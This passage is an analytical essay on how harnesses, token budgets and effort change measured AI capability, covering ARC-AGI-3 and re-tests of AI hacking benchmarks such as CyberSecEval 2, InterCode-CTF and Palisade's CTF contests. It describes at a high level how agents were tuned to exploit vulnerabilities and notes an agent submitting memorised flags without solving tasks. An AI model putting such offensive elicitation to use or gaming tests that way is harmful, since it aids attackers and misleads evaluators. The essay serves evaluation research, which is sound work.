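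Greenblatt also gave a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year and $10 million of computing could train GPT-4o to outperform a typical online crowd worker, for under $100 per puzzle. That is very close to the "feasible" standard in the AI Impacts survey. Nobody is known to have run this test on GPT-4o itself. After o3's result, Greenblatt thought his predictions had been reasonable and perhaps a little underconfident about progress.

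### One model, one harness, two games

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and accepts a few keys and clicks. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Foundation included a game only if at least two members of the public finished it on their first try.

The scoring is harsh. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level score is (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game carries only 1/15 of the weight. A system that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score 25%. One that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score under 7%. When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four leading models listed.

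In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25 public games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% both ways.

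Before the experiment, the zero scores on TR87 and BP35 were indistinguishable. The ability needed for TR87 turned out to be almost entirely latent. The second zero on BP35 makes it somewhat less likely that the ability needed there was latent too, but trying a single harness is a limited search for latent ability.

Later results suggest that BP35 was not far out of reach. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the system averaged 98.98% across the 25 public games. Even with perfect scores on the other 24 games, it would have needed at least 74% on BP35 to reach that average.

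The team measured that figure on games anyone could study, reran the low-scoring games with a second model, and kept the higher score, so it is not from a controlled test. The models were newer than Opus 4.6, so it is still unknown whether Opus 4.6 could have managed BP35 with a better harness.

### Two scores for Astra

The Foundation at first used only a bare setup, now called the Standard harness, for its official scores. The model sees the game, replies with a move, and on the next turn gets back the text of its reply. It loses the hidden reasoning behind that reply, except for what it wrote down as notes.

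OpenAI was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, because the model had recently solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company turned on two features of its ordinary programming interface. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, shortens a long history so that it still fits in the model's context. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of a game called cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on.

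This casts some doubt on earlier explanations for the low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and attributed most failures to faulty reasoning. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 kept switching between theories, comparing one game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong in turn. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like that. The loss is a worse explanation for Opus 4.7's other habit of settling on a wrong theory and sticking to it. Both models are also older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison is only suggestive.

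OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, provides the cleanest measurement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists Astra's best semi-private scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses the same kind of memory features OpenAI had turned on in July. Those two scores come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 36 points higher with the adapter than with the Standard harness. At the "low" setting, it scored 80 points higher, 98.0% compared with 17.5%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

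Better elicitation was also cheaper here. A full run at the highest setting cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it. Greenblatt and Poetiq had paid heavily for their gains, but closing an elicitation gap doesn't always take a lot of computing. Astra's gap came from discarding work that the model had already done.

Later models have similar gaps. The figures below combine Faisal's article with the list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

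| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not labelled) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness even affects which model scores highest. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the Standard harness but slightly trails both OpenAI models in the other column.

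### Whether harness gains count

The Foundation argued in April 2026 that gains from a specially built harness are weak evidence of general ability. It wanted to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for, and a harness contains some of its designer's intelligence. To demonstrate this, it released a "harness" that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The same problem arises less obviously when a designer writes in strategies that suit these games, or trains a model on thousands of imitations of them. The official leaderboard would therefore give every model the same short prompt and no tools.

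The argument is sound as far as the purpose goes, but the Opus 4.6 experiment supports it less well than the Foundation suggests. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that harness performance does not carry over from games the designers had seen to games they had not. But the Duke harness did carry over to some new games, though not to others. With it, Opus 4.6 got a near-top score on TR87, which was not among the three games the researchers had worked with.

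For many purposes, the best achievable score matters most. A company deciding whether to automate a job will use whatever software makes the model work, and so will someone planning a crime. The 7.8% score would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know in July whether GPT-5.6 could be useful in an unfamiliar environment.

The line between a model and its harness also shifts over time. The Foundation points out that step-by-step prompting began as a technique outsiders used with GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built the idea into o1. It expects the best harness ideas to keep moving into the products. When they do, a gain that once required a harness shows up in the next model's score without one, and people count it as progress in AI.

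In September the Foundation began publishing both scores, clearly labelled, because it said they measure different things. That seems right. It would help to separate the harnesses further. The Provider Adapter only preserves a model's memory and would be equally useful in other long tasks, so a gain from it is much harder to dismiss as overfitting than a gain from a harness that contains ideas about how to play these particular games.

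Greenblatt did agree with the Foundation that elicitation could massively improve ARC scores without a similar improvement on more realistic tasks, so he preferred tests that put AI systems in the role of research engineers.

### Did laboratories train for the games?

A harness is at least visible. Training is not, and developers may have targeted these tests without saying so.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen a good deal of data from the first two versions of ARC in training. The Foundation gave it some puzzles as plain numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether this exposure was deliberate, or how much it had raised the score.

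Keeping the test puzzles secret only partly prevents laboratories from training for them. A laboratory can use a model to generate millions of puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that produced correct ones. The private puzzles may then resemble puzzles the model has trained on. The Foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the secret games unlike the 25 public ones, but a laboratory could still build a wide range of games to train on.

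It is unclear whether any of them did. ARC Prize's report on o3 included a note about training on ARC puzzles, but its report on Astra includes nothing comparable. The scores don't settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, score almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That gap could mean that Anthropic targeted the games, that it trained its models harder for long tasks of all kinds, or that the two tests used different harnesses, which the list does not label.

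Three developers also passed 97% within ten weeks of one another. This is equally consistent with general progress having made the games easy and with all three having practised.

Contest entrants have to be more open, and they give different accounts of their gains. In June 2026, ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose entry ran a small open Qwen model. The team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to see images, and found that hand-made tools hurt performance. Tufa later won the full contest with a score of 72.56%.

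*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a larger Qwen model on a single graphics card. The agent kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Its developers compressed the model to fit the hardware and, in one version, added reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices combined. The entry was heavily tailored to the contest, but it still relied on a strong open model that someone else had trained for general use.

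No entrant won the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered for the first eligible agent to score 100%. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on the semi-private games, but it is a closed model that cannot run offline. This is another case in which a prize went unclaimed mostly because of the rules.

### Targeting or better models

One way to estimate how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from targeting and how much from better models is to hold one fixed at a time. With the Standard harness throughout, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, so newer models added about 62 points. The adapter then added another 37. On this accounting, better models accounted for most of the rise, although the 62 points include the effect of any practice games the models' developers used.

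Counting the harness first gives almost the opposite answer. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% alone and 95.4% with the harness of Zeng and colleagues. If those figures are right, the harness added 82 points, and a better model could add at most 5 more. The public games are easier and the team could study them, so 82 points is probably too high for secret games. Even perfect data would not settle how much of the gain to attribute to each, because a good harness and a better model can fix the same failure, and the fix is credited to whichever is counted first.

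Small networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles show more clearly what targeting can do alone, because they do not start from a general language model. In 2025 one with 7 million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. By late 2026 another, with 76 million, had reached 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder's system, which uses a large pretrained model, scored 87.2% on the same leaderboard. Targeting without a general model therefore achieved about two-fifths of a top entry's score. The rest required both the pretrained model and a lot of engineering around it, so better models alone do not explain the difference.

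None of these proportions is a sound estimate for abilities that nobody has tried to reach. ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and thousands of teams then work on them. Sampling thousands of attempts worked on the first two versions because they come with worked examples that let a program discard wrong answers, and many neglected tasks have no such check.

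The three ARC tests show that a leading model can score near zero on a task it is almost able to do, and that people can discover this within days. One inexpensive experiment remains, which is to run Opus 4.6 on the secret games with the harnesses of late 2026. It would show how much of the ability that seemed absent in March was already there. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and could plan such reruns from the start, testing each model on the first day and again a year later.

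## Hacking tests repeated with more effort

Misleading scores do little harm on grid puzzles, but they matter more on hacking tests because developers and governments use those tests to judge how dangerous a model is. Cybersecurity is also the one dangerous field where outsiders have competed to raise AI scores, partly because a computer can check the results, for example by detecting whether a program crashes.

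### The first re-tests, in 2024

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Some tests asked for an input that would make a small program misbehave, and most models scored zero in the buffer overflow category. The paper concluded that the models of the time "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense". Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, used a harness called Naptime and reported far higher scores in two of Meta's categories.

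The other well-known re-test used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" puzzles at high-school level. The solver has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately insecure system. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, raised the scores.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites three score increases from this work as evidence that first reports understate what models can do. Only one of the three compares scores from the same model, but the original write-ups contain a same-model comparison for each.

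| Test | Rise as quoted | Same model before and after? | Rise for one model on the same tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | 5% to 100% | Yes | 2% to 100% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% to 76% | Apparently not | 12% to 55% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| InterCode-CTF | 40% to 92% | No | 30% to 92% (GPT-4o) |

In Meta's tests, the model saw a program's source code and had to answer in a fixed format, without reasoning first or running anything. Naptime let the model browse the code, write Python scripts, use a debugger and check its own answers, in up to 16 steps per attempt. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. Without the tools, 20 attempts raised its score only from 2% to 20%. All of those successes were partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected further attempts in Meta's setup to level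 off at around 50%, well short of the 100% the model reached with tools.

The memory-corruption result is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's own tests, so the 24% presumably belongs to another model. Glazunov and Brand also improved crash detection and removed an easy solution that Meta had not intended from some of the programs. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 12% in the original setup, 32% with better crash detection and 20 attempts, and 55% with Naptime and 20 attempts. The tools therefore added about 23 points, while better crash detection and more attempts added 20.

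Adding one sentence to the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 26% on buffer overflow with Naptime and 20 attempts, but 72% once the prompt included an instruction to look for a vulnerability and exploit it. Even so, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could help professional researchers much, because the test programs were small and always contained a flaw, while real software is far larger.

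### Five weeks on InterCode

Petrov and Volkov attribute both InterCode scores to GPT-4o, but according to Turtayev and colleagues, the 40% came from the older GPT-4 on all 100 tasks. The 92% is GPT-4o's score on the 85 tasks left after they dropped 15, mostly because those needed websites that were no longer available.

The correction makes the gap larger. With the original harness, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. With the new harness and five attempts, it solved 79. GPT-4o could therefore solve at least 53 of the 59 tasks it had failed on its single attempt. If all 59 were latent, five weeks of work uncovered 90% of them, which corresponds to hE = 2.3 in the effort model. At that rate, a team uncovers half of the remaining latent tasks every week and a half.

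Most of the faults were mundane. The original harness showed the model only its last five actions, cut each result to 500 characters and stopped after ten turns, so the model often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. GPT-4o also did worse in this harness than GPT-4, which solved 40 of the same 85 tasks, so anyone comparing the two would have thought hacking ability was declining. No single repair explains the improvement. The best version solved 81 tasks with some help from a stronger model, and removing any one repair lowered that total by 3 to 8.

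Some of the answers may have been in the training data. An agent sometimes submitted the flag of an unrelated puzzle, and when the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. This casts doubt on the 92% as a measure of skill. It casts less doubt on the rise in the score, because GPT-4o had the same training under the old harness, although longer runs gave it more chances to guess.

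### Palisade's two competitions

In March 2025 Palisade invited other people to try. Its first contest, AI vs. Humans, was run with the training company Hack The Box, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes. The 20 challenges involved breaking codes and taking programs apart to see how they work, and an agent could do all of them without contacting another computer. Palisade tested its own agent on older puzzles and chose a difficulty at which it expected AI to solve about half.

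A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box competition. This event had 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the previous event.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | did not enter |
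| Cyagent | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | did not enter | 3 |

Palisade's forecast for AI vs. Humans was much too low. React&Plan, the kind of agent Palisade had used to set the difficulty, solved 14 challenges instead of the forecast of about 10, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The best AI finished 20th among 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one challenge.

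Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours on the agent, mainly adjusting prompts so that the model would inspect a task carefully, stop guessing and use suitable tools. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours and got the same score, 19 out of 20, though their agent was faster. So most of the benefit of working on an agent seems to come early. But Imperturbable's developer started from Claude Code and another existing harness, which had taken other people far longer to build. Extra work also could have raised the score by at most one point.

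At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges, while the Claude Code agent that had matched it a week earlier solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with an external machine, which Palisade's harness was not designed for.

This is probably not the full explanation. About 21 challenges needed no external machine, and even if all five of the Claude Code agent's successes were among them, it solved under a quarter of them, compared with 95% the week before. Those challenges must have been harder too, or the agent had some other problem. Petrov and Volkov also don't list the model behind every agent, so CAI may have had a better one.

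An evaluator who entered only Palisade's Claude Code agent would have reported that AI could solve 8% of the challenges, and one who entered only CAI would have reported 32%. A model that cannot reach the target machine gets the same score as one that reaches it but cannot solve the challenge. An evaluator could usually tell the two apart from the logs, but a reader normally sees only the score.

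### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the agency behind the driverless desert race, ran a much larger contest from 2023 to 2025, with $29.5 million in prizes. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws. The figures below come mainly from DARPA's announcements (2024) and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

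| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws that at least one system found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws that at least one system repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found as well | 1 | 18 |
| Language-model credits per team | $5,000 | $50,000 |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so some accounts have lower percentages.

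The improvement is as striking as the one between the two desert races, but many things changed at once. Language models got better during the year. Teams had more money and three unscored practice rounds, and they could run their systems on their own cloud accounts instead of in the semifinal's tightly restricted setup. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the semifinal also accepted a repair only from a system that had found the flaw itself, a rule the organisers dropped for the final.

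The flaws in the final were not especially hard to find either. Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software varied inputs until something breaks, and under laboratory conditions it found 34 of the 63. The contestants found 22 that the fuzzer missed, a result Zhang and colleagues credit largely to language models.

Reliability had a large effect on the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, mostly because its system kept working for all six days while the systems in second and third place stopped partway. Another team had the second-best score for finding flaws but earned only 14 points for repairs, against Atlanta's 171, because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Zhang and colleagues think that a system that only applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

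The teams spent less than half of their budgets in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts their combined spending at $359,000 of the $945,000 available. That included $82,000 on language models, out of $350,000 set aside for them. The 86% is therefore not the most that the models of 2025 could do.

The semifinal was a very poor guide to the following year's results. However, the contest doesn't show how much of the improvement was already possible with 2024 models. The finalists had to publish their code, so someone could now test this by running the 2025 systems with 2024 models on the semifinal's flaws.

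### Larger budgets for the same model

By 2026 evaluators had better harnesses, but they still often stopped the model early. They usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised the limits on their private hacking tests, and AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

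Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. The effort model predicts something like this when tasks vary widely in how quickly effort leads to success, because each increase brings more tasks within reach. With this pattern, each equal gain takes twice as much additional budget as the one before.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain in terms of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger token budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

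*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 71 hacking tasks on which all ten models were still improving when they had used all 50 million tokens. But on a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before its 100 million tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. That plateau is much better evidence of inability than a low score from a short run, although a different harness might still help.

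A larger token budget doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work. In the hacking tests, the model could see whether it had succeeded, so the elicitation gaps there may be larger than in fields where feedback is slow or unclear.

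### Were Mythos's discoveries already within reach?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company set up a programme called Project Glasswing to limit access to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. Sceptics soon asked whether older models could have found the same flaws if anyone had made the effort.

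Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a weakness in a program from exploiting it, which means building something that takes advantage of it. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a clear improvement on simulated attacks with many stages.

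The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, so a better model and much more effort arrived together. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) adds that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their findings.

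Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Other AI tools had already checked the code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main advantages of Mythos were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. But its record on Firefox suggests that Mythos was also better at finding flaws, since it accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April.

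AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, ran the best-known test of older and smaller models. It has an obvious interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos, and Anthropic has the opposite interest. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the relevant pieces of code for two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

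Critics replied that AISLE had done the hard part itself. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to looking for a needle in a few straws instead of a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owners' permission), points out that AISLE's prompt for OpenBSD also hinted at what to look for. Anthropic had essentially told Mythos to find a vulnerability in the whole program, though Fort notes that Anthropic's harness also ranked the files by how exposed they were to attack.

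AISLE's own follow-up shows why the amount of code being searched matters. It ran six of the models on the FreeBSD code before and after the repair, three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If one piece of code in a thousand had a serious flaw, an alarm with those error rates would raise the chance of a flaw from 0.1% to only 0.15%. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the repaired code closely resembled the faulty version, but a person checking the results would still spend most of their time on false alarms.

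Some of the pointing can be automated. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models inside a system that narrowed the search, though it did not claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE also says its system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished looking.

Two other tests of older models had conflicting results. Semgrep, which also sells tools for scanning code, gave several models the right files and told them to find vulnerabilities. According to the penetration tester's essay, none found either flaw, and most runs still failed when Semgrep named the exact function. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that another company, Vidoc, got Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Semgrep had tested Opus 4.6 too, so unless luck explains the model's different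 results on the same flaw, the setup made the difference.

These tests suggest that older models already had much of the ability to find such flaws, but often lacked a system for deciding where to look and which reported flaws were real. There is much less reason to think that older models had a similar untapped ability to exploit flaws. AISLE asked its models only to describe how an attack might work, not to build one. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known browser flaws, Mythos Preview achieved full control with 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 with one or two. A bigger effort with GPT-5.5 might have narrowed this gap, but probably would not have closed it.

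### What a re-test can isolate

Nobody can now say how much of the 26-year wait for Feynman's tiny text was due to a lack of effort. That kind of question is much easier to settle for a fixed version of an AI model. GPT-4o did not improve during Palisade's five weeks, and the team used ordinary tools, so a lack of effort explains the whole delay in that case.

A re-test can also change one thing at a time, which is how Glazunov and Brand could separate the benefit of better tools from the benefit of more attempts. MacCready's victory can't be broken down this way, because nobody can rerun 1977 with the larger prize and the old wing. The AI Cyber Challenge and the surge in discoveries under Glasswing are closer to his case than to a re-test, since the models and the effort changed together. Unlike most prize histories, a re-test can also record an effort that failed, such as Sonnet 4.5's long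 stall on the simulated network.

The typical gap is probably smaller than the 62 points on InterCode, because people have little reason to re-test a score that already looks right, or to publish the result when weeks of work add two points. Glazunov and Brand picked Meta's benchmark because they thought its method made the tasks unrealistically difficult, and Turtayev and colleagues found a harness that stopped agents before they could submit their answers. Measuring the typical gap would require re-testing a random sample of hacking scores.

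## Milestones that no contest aimed at

Contests and re-tests both start with somebody choosing a task. A list of tasks written for another purpose is less selective, because it will include some that developers later pursued and others they ignored. The most useful one comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), in which Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, whether or not any laboratory wanted to do them.

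### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023) checked which of the tasks AI systems had publicly done. The systems had done 10, and the researchers' forecasts implied about 9. Levermore also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A single random shuffle of their forecasts among the tasks scored 0.31, so the researchers apparently had some idea which abilities would come first.

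Nobody can observe feasibility directly, so Levermore had to rely on what laboratories had disclosed. As a result, an easy task that nobody attempted counts against the forecasters.

In most of their mistakes, the researchers forecast video games too early or text and coding tasks too late. They gave eight tasks at least even odds of being feasible by early 2022. By Levermore's deadline, AI had done four of them, but not three video games or folding laundry. It had also done six of the other 24 tasks. The median forecast for each of those six was 2026, and four of them mainly required writing text or code.

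The table sorts ten of the tasks by how hard people were trying. The third column is a judgement, and "not done" means not done by February 2023.

| Task | Even odds by | Effort aimed at it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Heavy and commercial | Done by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Heavy: yearly academic contests, then large laboratories | Done by February 2023 |
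| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Heavy, but mostly at similar competitions | Near-perfect score on a past paper in 2025 |
| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | Heavy until 2019 | Not done |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2022 | Moderate: robotics laboratories and start-ups | Not done |
| Win at Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | Moderate, but mostly at a two-hour version | Not done |
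| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | Light: a small yearly contest | Not done |
| Beat a human in a 5 km race | 2026 | Heavy on walking, light on racing | Not done |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | Light; came with general language models | Done by February 2023 |
| Explain its own game play | 2026 | Light; came with general language models | Done by February 2023 |

Effort alone does not explain which tasks AI achieved. AI achieved the two tasks that drew the least effort at least three years before the median forecast, but did not achieve some tasks that had serious competitors. Whether a task consisted mainly of writing predicts the outcome better than whether anyone competed for it, although ten hand-picked tasks are weak evidence.

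The forecasters' worst miss was Angry Birds, a milestone they gave even odds by 2020 and 90% by 2022. University teams have entered programs in a small contest on unseen levels since 2012, but it never attracted funding like that for Go or StarCraft. In the effort model, several years of failure by a few small teams amount to a low hE. The forecast was about what a rich laboratory could do in a year, so it may have been right even though Levermore had to mark it wrong. Levermore also marked it before the arrival of the agents that now finish the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

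DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019, which is short of beating the best, and DeepMind then turned to other projects. On Atari games, researchers competed on a standard test that allows two hours of practice, while the survey's version allows only 20 minutes. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero had beaten average human performance on the two-hour test.

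The 5 km race milestone is for two-legged robots. The median researcher gave it a 50% chance of being met by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2036. Levermore's "not done" rating is a poor guide to what robots can do today, because Beijing began holding road races for humanoid robots in 2025.

In competition mathematics, by contrast, AI progressed faster than the researchers expected. They gave it even odds of winning the Putnam, a notoriously hard exam for North American undergraduates, by 2051. In November 2025, about 26 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. But a trading firm had set up a $10 million prize fund in 2023 for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several laboratories had been training models for problems of that kind, which also prepared them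 for the Putnam.

The longer list of 39 tasks from October 2023 will be less useful for studying neglected abilities, at least at first. Researchers gave AI at least an even chance of completing each of these tasks by 2028: building a payment-processing website, downloading and fine-tuning a language model, and writing a song that listeners could mistake for a popular musician's. The first two are software work, which laboratories already have strong reasons to make AI better at.

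### One factor behind many scores

How often an ability comes along with its neighbours depends on how closely abilities are linked. The best-known measure of this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Few models have taken all 41 tests, so Epoch works out how hard the tests are relative to each other from the models that have taken several. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that a single number C_m describes the capability of model m. Its expected score on benchmark b then follows a logistic curve:

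score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b·(C_m − D_b)))

Here D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

One number per model fits the data well. Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

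Estimates of how much variance this common factor explains vary a good deal. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explains about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Epoch included some unusual ones, such as a factory-building game, and estimated many missing scores. Zhu used only configurations with all twelve scores, and one company had run every test in the same harness.

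Some of the common factor reflects the passage of time. If models get better at algebra and at cookery advice every year, for unrelated reasons, any 2026 model will beat any 2023 model at both, and the scores will correlate strongly even though neither skill helps with the other. Zhu found that release date explains about half the variation in the common factor. Adjusting for the date lowered the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no drop.

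The *ADELE technical blog* raises the related problem that factor analysis will miss an ability that nearly every model of a generation has, because that ability cannot explain differences between them. Factor analysis will also miss an ability that nearly every model lacks, and models usually lack the abilities that nobody has tried to reach.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. An ability nobody had tried to build would often emerge anyway in the deep world, but would stay missing in the contingent world until somebody worked on it.

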